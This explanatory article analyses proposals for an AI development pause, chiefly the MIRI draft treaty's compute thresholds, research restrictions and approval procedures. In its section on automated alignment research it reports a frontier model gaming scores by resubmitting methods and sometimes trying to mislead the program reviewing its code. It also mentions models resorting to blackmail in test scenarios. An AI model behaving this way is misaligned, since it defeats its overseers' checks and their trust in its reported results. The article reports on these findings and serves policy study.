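# Who decides which AI research is permitted during a regulatory pause, and how a state that stays out would be handled

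## What a regulatory pause is and why it must rule on research

A regulatory pause is a stop, or a cap, on the development of advanced AI that a state imposes by law or several states impose by treaty. People who want one usually fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. No binding international pause is known to exist, so the debate is about proposals.

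In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a detailed draft treaty with fifteen articles (the "MIRI draft"). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while existing AI remains in use. A domestic counterpart, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is before the US Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. The bill would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and its safety rules, according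 to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Companies also pause voluntarily, but unlike a regulatory pause, a voluntary one is on the company's own terms. In November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, as The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported. Anthropic set the length of the delay and judges whether the work is good enough, and no outsider could stop it from resuming early. In a voluntary accord, several companies make the same kind of promise, but each can still withdraw. Amodei has argued that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to put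 the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

A pause and a permanent ban differ in how they end. The Sanders–Casar bill contains both. Its pause would lapse once the new department had its rules in place, but its prohibition on superintelligence would stand until Congress passed another law. Landes draws this distinction in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The MIRI draft is harder to classify. Its halt is meant to be temporary, but it has no end date and would last until researchers solve a problem they may never solve, so it could turn out to be permanent.

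There are also borderline cases. Amodei says he opposes a pause, but he wants a law that would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose capabilities are too advanced for its safeguards. A company whose training run is blocked under that law may see little difference between the block and a pause.

### What a training run is

Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers called weights. The biggest systems have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. An automated process called a training run finds these weights. For a language model, the computer takes a stretch of text, uses the current weights to predict the next word fragment, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the error smaller. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months.

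All of this is arithmetic, and the usual measure of a run's size is the total number of operations, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

The factor of six comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four to work out the correction. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, so training it took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

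A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which a run needs approval or is illegal. The MIRI draft forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and imposes no requirements below that. MIRI's *Summary* also lists a separate limit of 10²³ for post-training (further training of an existing model). The Sanders–Casar bill starts much higher, at 10²⁵, and the head of the new department would adjust the figure every year. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the first of which was GPT-4. The bill would therefore leave unrestricted a good deal of near-frontier work that the MIRI draft would forbid.

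People who design pauses like to use training computation as the measure because a developer can estimate it before the run starts. Large runs also need thousands of expensive chips, most of which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (July 2025) treats computation as the main point at which governments could intervene, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" built around a training threshold.

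### Why a cap on computation does not hold

AI improves through better data and algorithms as well as more computation. Algorithms here are the methods by which a computer turns data and arithmetic into a working model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) describes Chinchilla, which was trained with the same computing budget as an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights but was trained on about four times as much text, and it performed better. The improvement came from dividing the budget differently between model size and text, and required no extra chips. This is an example of algorithmic progress, which means finding better methods that reach the same capability with less computation.

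Now suppose a treaty sets a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for any given capability by a factor *r* each year. After *t* years, a developer can match the best model that the original cap allowed with only 10²⁴ / *r*ᵗ FLOP. To keep capability where it was, the cap has to shrink at the same speed. It reaches 10²² when *r*ᵗ = 100, that is, when

*t* = log 100 / log *r*

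The MIRI draft uses *r* = 3, which gives about 4.2 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates *r* at about 6, which gives about 2.6 years.

The MIRI draft requires no approval or monitoring for training runs below 10²² FLOP. If nobody moved the thresholds, then about four years into the pause a developer could use an unmonitored run to produce a model as good as one from the largest run the treaty allowed on its first day. A run of 10²² FLOP would take sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips under three weeks at 40% of their peak speed, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them about five years. MIRI prices that many chips at very roughly $500,000 and compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

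These rates are not very reliable. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8x per year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x. The later estimate of 6x per year uses a different measure (scores on many benchmarks, placed on one common scale) and is above that range.

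| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cap after 1 year | Cap after 2 years | Years until the cap reaches 10²² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8x (slow end of the 2024 range) | 5.5 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10²³ | 7.8 |
| 3x (MIRI draft) | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| 5.3x (fast end of the 2024 range) | 1.9 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²² | 2.8 |
| 6x (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 |

All of these figures also describe a period in which researchers could test ideas on ever larger machines. A cap would prevent that, and some improvements only show up at large scale, so progress might well slow down. But Scher and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems themselves do the research, which would speed progress up. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

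A cap is still useful. The MIRI draft's cap is well below the computation behind today's largest models, so even if research were unrestricted, developers would need time to get back to where they are now. If research made training 3x more efficient each year, they would need about four years to get the results of a 10²⁶ FLOP run from 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that only wanted to stop for a year, say to write safety rules, could probably manage with a cap alone, but a halt that may last decades must also restrict research.

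The authorities could lower the cap every year, up to a point, and the MIRI draft lets its technical body do so. But each cut brings more people under the rule, from companies to universities and eventually to owners of ordinary hardware, and smaller forbidden runs are easier to hide. The alternative is to slow the improvement of algorithms by restricting research. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research on methods that would greatly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or sharply cut the computation it needs, and on more efficient AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also combines a cap with limits on research. Its limits extend to distributed training, in which developers spread one run over many separate sites. Distributed training weakens a cap without making any model more capable, because inspectors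 can no longer look for one big building full of chips.

A cap on training also leaves the use of finished models unrestricted, and a finished model can do AI research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists limits on inference (running a trained model) and on post-training as capacities that a halt may need in addition to limits on training.

Once a pause covers research, enforcing it requires judgement as well as numerical limits. An inspector can count chips, but someone has to examine the content of a new training method to tell whether it is a harmless convenience or a tenfold saving in computation, and sometimes nobody knows until they have tried it. So the first problem for any long pause is who rules on research, and by what standard.

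The second is what happens when a state does not take part. Critics object that a pause would let a rival take the lead. A less familiar worry also follows from the arithmetic above. If researchers in a country outside the agreement find and publish a more efficient training method, the computation needed falls everywhere, including in the countries that signed.

### The political situation in late 2026

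As of early December 2026, none of the main initiatives requires AI developers to pause. US federal policy leans against such a requirement. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

Much of the pressure for a slowdown has come from inside the industry. In July, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *The Perils of Pausing AI*, in the Washington Free Beacon, quotes the letter as asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the means to slow down but did not ask for a stop. Amodei followed in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarized his plan as independent evaluators embedded in the companies, joint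 control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China alongside export controls.

At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

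On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successors. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a starting point for shared safety standards that argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Casar replied to Amodei that slowing down is not enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

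The United States and China have agreed to little more than talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September, and that the White House said the two sides would meet by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the comparison nor the channel limits anyone's training or research.

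Trump and Xi Jinping did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue itself has held a session. Also on 19 November, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", in remarks that The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reproduces. That position is hard to reconcile with a treaty like MIRI's, at least under this president.

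That leaves Congress, where both versions of the Sanders–Casar bill are still in committee. The bill would bind developers if it passed, and it also calls for international agreements to keep superintelligence from being built abroad, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders and other lawmakers have separately proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which would limit computation but not algorithms.

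When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Landes reports that the Democrats have since won both chambers in the midterm elections. Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Its chances are better than they were in September, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

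## Where the line between permitted and prohibited research could run

A rule for which research may continue during a pause could depend on the size of the training run, whether the techniques are on an approved list, the topic, or the purpose of the work. The MIRI draft uses all four criteria.

### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a threshold on training compute. Scher and colleagues would rather set limits by what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute, measured in FLOP, as a proxy. This rule treats a model that reads X-rays the same as a general-purpose chatbot if both take the same compute to train, and it doesn't cover most small-scale research.

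A list of approved techniques prohibits everything not on it by default. Under the MIRI draft, any run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist", and inspectors check the training code against it. These methods include the model's structure, how data is selected, how developers split the work between chips, and much else, but not prompting (changing the wording of a request to a finished model). Inspectors only have to decide whether a method is new, not whether it is dangerous, but this means harmless new methods also have to wait for approval.

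If the rules ban a list of topics, all other research is legal, so somebody has to judge whether a given project falls under a banned topic.

Finally, a rule can permit or prohibit research according to its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this by letting states use toxic chemicals for certain peaceful ends. This kind of rule allows the most useful work but is the easiest to abuse, since the same code can serve several purposes and a researcher can lie about which one they intend. The MIRI draft partly addresses this problem: if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the other states may presume that the aim was superintelligence, whatever the developer claims. The draft also lets its technical body make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

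### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

The topic list is in Article VIII. It restricts research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and it names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed
- methods for spreading training over sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the training thresholds
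- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Algorithmic progress explains the first item, and the other three are mostly about keeping the agreement enforceable. Scher and colleagues point out that each generation of AI chips uses less electricity for the same work, so a data centre full of better chips would be easier to hide. They also worry about new ways of manufacturing chips, because governments can track chips only while a few very complex factories make nearly all of them.

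Decentralised training is a threat for a similar reason. The MIRI draft lets anyone own as many as sixteen H100s without monitoring. Sixty sets of sixteen chips, working together, could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month if the slow connections between sites didn't delay training. This would be illegal, since the draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, but each site would look like a small, permitted cluster. At present, slow connections delay training a great deal, and Article VIII restricts research that would reduce this slowdown.

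Restricted research is either banned or controlled. Controlled research may continue, but the state must monitor it and open it to review. The text leaves a division of the technical body to decide which category each of the four kinds of research belongs in. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the same two categories and also leaves open which research belongs in them.

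A ban also covers people who never run an experiment. States must not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, supply controlled tools or chips for it, or help others collaborate on it, and they must stop people within their borders from doing so. Scher and colleagues are thinking of cases where a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Without the wider ban, each of the three governments could say that the research happened somewhere else. The drawback is that a university lecturer who explains a banned method to students would be breaking the law.

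The draft exempts and encourages work on specific applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. The exemption applies only if the work doesn't advance "general cognitive capabilities", and this condition will be hard to apply to some of the most valuable projects. For example, the draft also exempts "scientific discovery", but a system that makes discoveries across many sciences would probably need quite general abilities.

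An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, restricted more research. It appeared in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It restricted any improvement to frontier methods, however small, that would make AI more capable or more efficient. It also restricted training methods suited to consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November version added an exemption for applied research and a list of approved techniques, and it limited the restriction on training methods to general-purpose systems and large gains.

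### Safety research that also raises capability

People who want a pause usually want safety research to continue during it, because a pause that ends with nobody knowing more about controlling AI has only delayed the problem. But a lot of safety research also makes AI more capable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) that also makes models more useful. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Developers use this to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. But people also prefer correct and useful answers, and the same procedure helped turn raw text predictors into products that hundreds of millions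 of people use.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, contributes to AI development less directly. Researchers might use it to find out whether a model is deceiving them. But if they learn which parts of a network affect its output, they may also learn which parts don't, and somebody can then train a smaller network for less money.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety and capability go together on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They gave 26 chat models a general capability score based on twelve benchmarks, then compared the models' ranking by that score with their ranking on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average.

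| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
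| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the tests closest to what human feedback optimises, and they behave much like capability tests, so a deciding body (the institution that rules on whether a project is permitted) couldn't accept a higher score on either as proof that a project was about safety. This similarity doesn't prove that research on human feedback raises capability, because a bigger model trained in exactly the same way would probably do better on both.

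These models are old now, but newer studies are just as mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured safety by how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour and capability by how highly users rate them, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between the two. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Across 21 of them, models with more general knowledge were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety), though the link was weaker in a larger set of models. They describe all their analyses as exploratory.

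Scores on tests of what a model knows about safe behaviour generally rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave often don't. Ren and colleagues notice this pattern but warn against assuming it holds without measuring. The correlation also depends on how a test is scored. In one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, a model judges whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. If the score gives equal weight to unsafe and harmless records, it correlates at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. If it counts only how many harmless records the model recognises as harmless, the correlation falls to 0.16. So whoever chooses the formula could decide whether the work looks like safety or capability research.

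It is a bad idea to permit or prohibit whole fields by name. Permitting all "alignment" research would let in work that mostly makes better products, and banning everything that improves capability would stop much of the work that a pause is supposed to make time for. It would be better to test each method by applying it to a model and measuring safety and capability before and after.

### Safety research that needs a frontier model

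Some safety research also requires a very capable model. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether frontier models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up the development of their successors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026).

Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model from Anthropic, acted as the researcher. It was assigned to fix ten known failures in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included deception, flattery and giving in to requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Five copies of Claude worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. A copy would read the literature and the other copies' results, propose a training method, write the code, and train the small model for about half an hour on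 one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Claude was not allowed to train the small model on Claude's own answers or on any benchmark data.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that Claude never saw. Chen and colleagues then compared the methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Anthropic reports that on deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers closed 20%. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to the humans, because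 they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early, unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised that version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

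A limit on training compute would barely affect the training in the main experiment. Half an hour on one of these chips is less than 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even 1,601 such runs, one for every method in the study, would total about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, still below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. But nobody could build an equivalent of Opus 4.8, the model that served as the researcher, because Anthropic almost certainly trained it with far more than the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

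The draft lets people keep using existing models, so work like this could continue with the models available when the pause began. But safety researchers wouldn't get a better assistant, and they couldn't check whether their methods still work on stronger models. These limits matter more the longer the pause lasts.

Scher and colleagues accept that drawback. They call relying on AI to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be good enough to solve the hard problems quickly, and better ones would be more dangerous to build. They also doubt that early systems would be trustworthy or controllable. The August study addresses only part of this concern. It shows that a model can make progress on failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to problems whose answers are hard to check, which are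 the ones that worry MIRI most. Chen's team also found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts. Usually the model resubmitted the same method to get a lucky score, but sometimes it tried to mislead the program that reviewed the code.

The setup itself is also hard to classify, because it searches for training methods that raise a score. If somebody replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of programming ability, almost the same code would be doing capability research of the kind that Article VIII restricts. A deciding body would have to keep checking what the system is optimising, because the operator could change it in minutes. The study's capability check, which rejects methods that make a model less capable, could help. A pause could add the opposite check, to flag methods that make a model much more capable.

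### Four proposals under each rule

Suppose that four research groups apply for permission on the same day, and that the deciding body uses the MIRI draft's numbers and categories.

| Proposal | Size of run | Approved techniques | Banned topics | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A medical model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Allowed if every technique is on the list | Allowed | Allowed |
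| An interpretability method that also cuts training cost | Allowed while the experiments are small | Allowed to study, but not to use in runs above 10²² FLOP | Restricted if the saving is dramatic | Depends on whether the aim or the effect counts |
| A test of a model's dangerous capabilities | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A new optimiser tested on a few chips | Allowed | Allowed to test, but not to use in runs above 10²² FLOP | Restricted if the gain is large | Depends on what it is for |

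The table's answer for the medical model assumes that the group trains it from scratch. Training an existing general model further on medical texts would be cheaper, but the limit for further training is 10²³ FLOP, so a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would be illegal unless the technical body granted an exception. This limit makes some sense, because further training of a strong general model could produce a stronger general model that also knows medicine.

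The interpretability method is the hardest of the four to classify. The researchers may care only about safety, and a rule based on aims would let them publish. Under Article VIII, it depends on whether the method dramatically reduces the cost of training general-purpose AI. They could perhaps publish what they learned about the model and withhold the part that makes training cheaper, but these will often be the same discovery. Controlled status seems sensible because it lets the work continue while somebody else checks the results.

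All the rules permit evaluations, in which researchers test, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Evaluators sometimes train a model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, but these training runs are usually small. A borderline case would be an evaluator who discovers a prompt that makes a model far better at programming. Article VIII's wording covers training methods, and a prompt isn't one, so it appears to be legal. However, the draft's commentary also mentions restricting better algorithms for running models.

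An optimiser is the procedure for adjusting a model's weights after each error. A better one could make every future training run cheaper, so it matters more to a long pause than the medical model does, yet the size rule would allow it without review. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need more than a month to reach 10²² FLOP. Scher cites an estimate that developers found about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s, which suggests that such cases are common. Experiments this small are also hard to detect.

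Under the MIRI draft, a project has to satisfy every rule that applies to it. The optimiser test could therefore be legal as a training run, with no need to report it, but illegal as research. The group would have to know about Article VIII and apply it to themselves. They might not be able to, because Scher also notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly at larger scale. They would need a bigger run to find out whether the optimiser's gain is large, and that run would be allowed to use only approved techniques.

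### Too vague or too broad

One objection is that researchers can't obey a line like this because they can't tell where it is. Article VIII depends on words such as "significantly", "dramatically" and "materially", and attaches no numbers to them. When the penalty could be prison, careful people will avoid anything doubtful, and a lot of harmless work will stop. Another objection is that the line covers too much. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers. They also say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

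They reply that they expect the restriction to do negligible damage outside AI, even if it has to be somewhat broad within the field. They also don't want to define the field too narrowly, because a ban on machine learning alone would encourage people to look for another route to superintelligence. Some advances are also large and come without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

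They also rely on revision. Researchers could ask whether a project is restricted, and the technical body could move the line as the science changes. This would help with vagueness, because a body that publishes its rulings would gradually build up examples that people can follow. But a three-year project that is legal when it starts could become illegal before it ends.

Narrower restrictions could miss much of the 3x yearly improvement that MIRI assumes, because much of it could come from small gains. Twelve improvements of 10% each multiply to about 3.1x. All twelve could be legal under the November text because none is dramatic, yet together they would weaken the cap as much as a year of progress at the assumed rate. The September version would have restricted all of them. The technical body could address this by counting the combined effect of related improvements, but then whether the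 twelfth group may publish would depend on what the other eleven had already done.

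## The approval procedure in the MIRI draft agreement

Under the MIRI draft agreement, two governments make the final decisions about which research is permitted, an international staff does the daily work, and each country punishes offenders within its own borders. Most of these arrangements are in Articles III, IV and XIV.

### The council, the technical body and the national agencies

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and others may join later. The council sets policy and a budget that its members fund. All members must agree before it does anything new; otherwise the existing rule stays. The council can invite other states to its debates and show them sensitive information, but only members make decisions.

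The Coalition Technical Body, an international staff led by a Director-General, sits under the council. The council appoints the Director-General for four years, may reappoint them once, and can dismiss them early. Because the council acts by consensus, neither government could dismiss the Director-General alone, but either could block a second term. A Director-General who wants a second term therefore has a reason to keep both governments happy.

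The technical body tracks chips, tests new models and keeps the list of approved techniques. Its Research Controls division decides which restricted research is banned and which may continue under monitoring. Every party sends a representative to this division, the only part of the approval procedure where small states have a seat. But each council member can veto any decision of the technical body, including this division's rulings.

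Each party must also have a national agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the restricted topics, tells them where the boundaries are, and penalises people who cross them. Penalties have to be proportionate and strong enough to deter, but the draft sets no minimum, so one country might impose a fine for a violation that another punishes with prison.

The draft agreement requires permission for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibits those above 10²⁴. For further training of a model that existed before the agreement, the prohibition starts at 10²³. Scher and colleagues explain this lower limit by noting that 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP existed by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can try to prevent large modifications.

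### A medical model, from report to stop order

Suppose a hospital group in Brazil wants to train a diagnostic model from scratch with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is half the cap and fifty times the level at which approval is required. A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about two weeks. Any cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s has to be in a declared, monitored facility, so the group would probably rent time in one.

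Article IV requires the state, not the developer, to report the run to the technical body before the run starts. The hospital group therefore has to go through its own government first. The draft doesn't specify which ministry files the report or how quickly, and it gives a developer no remedy if its government never files.

The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. For a hospital, the training data would be patient records. The technical body's staff may look at them only under supervision, with a log of who saw what and protection against copying. If the staff can't see enough, the technical body may refuse the run for that reason alone. It also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training.

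Next, US and Chinese inspectors go to the data centre, and both governments' inspectors must approve the run in writing before it can start. They check that the code uses only techniques on the whitelist. Either side may also withhold approval or demand changes, and the draft does not list valid grounds, set a deadline or require an explanation for a refusal. Article IV gives this power to the two countries by name. If India joined the council, it could veto decisions of the technical body, but it would have no inspectors who could refuse a run unless the council amended the article.

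If the hospital group wants to use a technique that isn't on the whitelist, the technical body would have to add it. The draft contains no procedure for requesting this and no standard for the technique to meet. A method that only helps with X-rays would probably be easy to approve, but one that makes all training cheaper would be much harder, because Article VIII is meant to keep such methods from spreading.

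The exceptions for medical technology might spare the hospital group some of this, although either council member can veto them. The Director-General judges which other activities are safe enough to exempt. An exception can create a presumption that the technical body will approve a run below the cap. It isn't clear how much this would help the hospital group, since the American and Chinese inspectors could probably still refuse.

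Once training starts, the technical body may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. If it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The draft doesn't define that phrase, but a diagnostic model that unexpectedly became good at designing viruses would be an obvious case. The technical body can also pause a whole class of runs, so the hospital group might have to stop training because of something that happened in another country.

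After training, the technical body may test the finished model, partly to learn whether the thresholds are still low enough. Other states don't get access to the model. However, Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that they can check compliance for themselves. Other clauses are meant to protect commercial secrets and sensitive data, but the draft doesn't reconcile them with Article X. A Brazilian company, for example, might reasonably worry that its training code would be passed to the governments of its two strongest competitors.

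### A researcher's question

A researcher who wants to test a new optimiser on a few chips may have no training run to report, but she still needs to know whether Article VIII restricts the test.

A researcher can learn the current categories from her national agency. If they don't make clear whether her work is permitted, she, her employer or her government can ask the Research Controls division. The division might let her continue freely, let her continue under monitoring, or tell her to stop. It can also propose a new boundary, which would affect everyone else in the field.

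A researcher who asks whether her work is permitted has to describe the idea to a body with representatives from every party. For some algorithms, a good description is most of what a competitor needs. The draft agreement has no specific rule on keeping such questions confidential, so a company with a valuable method might prefer to proceed without asking and risk a violation.

The procedure for answering is also unfinished. The draft has no deadline, no voting rule for the division, and no rule on whether the researcher may continue working while she waits. It doesn't settle whether a favourable answer would protect her from prosecution at home, or what would happen if the division later changed its mind. One of the council members could also veto the answer.

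A researcher may also make a discovery by accident, before she thinks to ask whether the work is permitted. The draft requires each national agency to set up a secure way to report and contain such discoveries, and to share the reports with the division. It doesn't promise that people who report will escape punishment, although governments that want these reports would probably have to offer that.

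### When the two governments disagree

Both members of the council can block a decision, but the effect of blocking depends on what happens by default.

| Decision | Who makes it | If only one of the two governments agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors of both states | The run doesn't start |
| Add a technique to the whitelist | Technical body, subject to veto | Developers can't use it above 10²² FLOP |
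| Exempt a type of work | Technical body, subject to veto | The normal rules apply |
| Pause a run that has started | Technical body, subject to veto | The run can continue |
| Lower a threshold in an emergency | Director-General | The old threshold returns after 30 days |
| Amend the agreement | Executive Council | The text stays as it is |

The emergency power exists because a new discovery could make the limits unsafe before the council can meet. If inaction would be a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundary of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the approval of the whole council to remain in force.

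Suppose somebody finds a way to train models with a third of the computation, and the Director-General cuts the cap from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the hospital group hasn't started its run, the run is illegal. If China or the United States then refuses to extend the cut, the old cap returns and the hospital group has lost a month. The draft has no rule for a run already under way when the cap falls.

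The draft also has no rule against issuing the same emergency change again on day 31. If the Director-General can do this, the council's approval matters much less than it appears to. If not, the emergency power only provides a month to negotiate. One government might even be able to cancel the change on the first day, since each has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but then specifying thirty days would have little point.

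Articles III and XIV differ slightly on ordinary changes to technical definitions. Article III has the technical body "propose" them, while Article XIV allows it to make them, subject to a veto. The difference matters when a government doesn't respond, because under Article XIV an ordinary change would then stand, whereas an emergency change would lapse without that government's approval.

Scher and colleagues consider consensus a strength because neither government can relax the limits alone under short-term pressure. They also want protection against overzealous officials who would impose restrictions with little benefit. But requiring consensus also makes the limits harder to tighten, and a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. The restrictions on research should slow algorithmic progress, though Scher and colleagues expect that some may continue.

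So a deadlock over thresholds favours the government that wants more capable AI. The other government can partly compensate by having its inspectors refuse runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but it can't do this below 10²², where nobody needs approval. Failing to lower the bottom threshold could therefore do more damage than failing to lower the cap.

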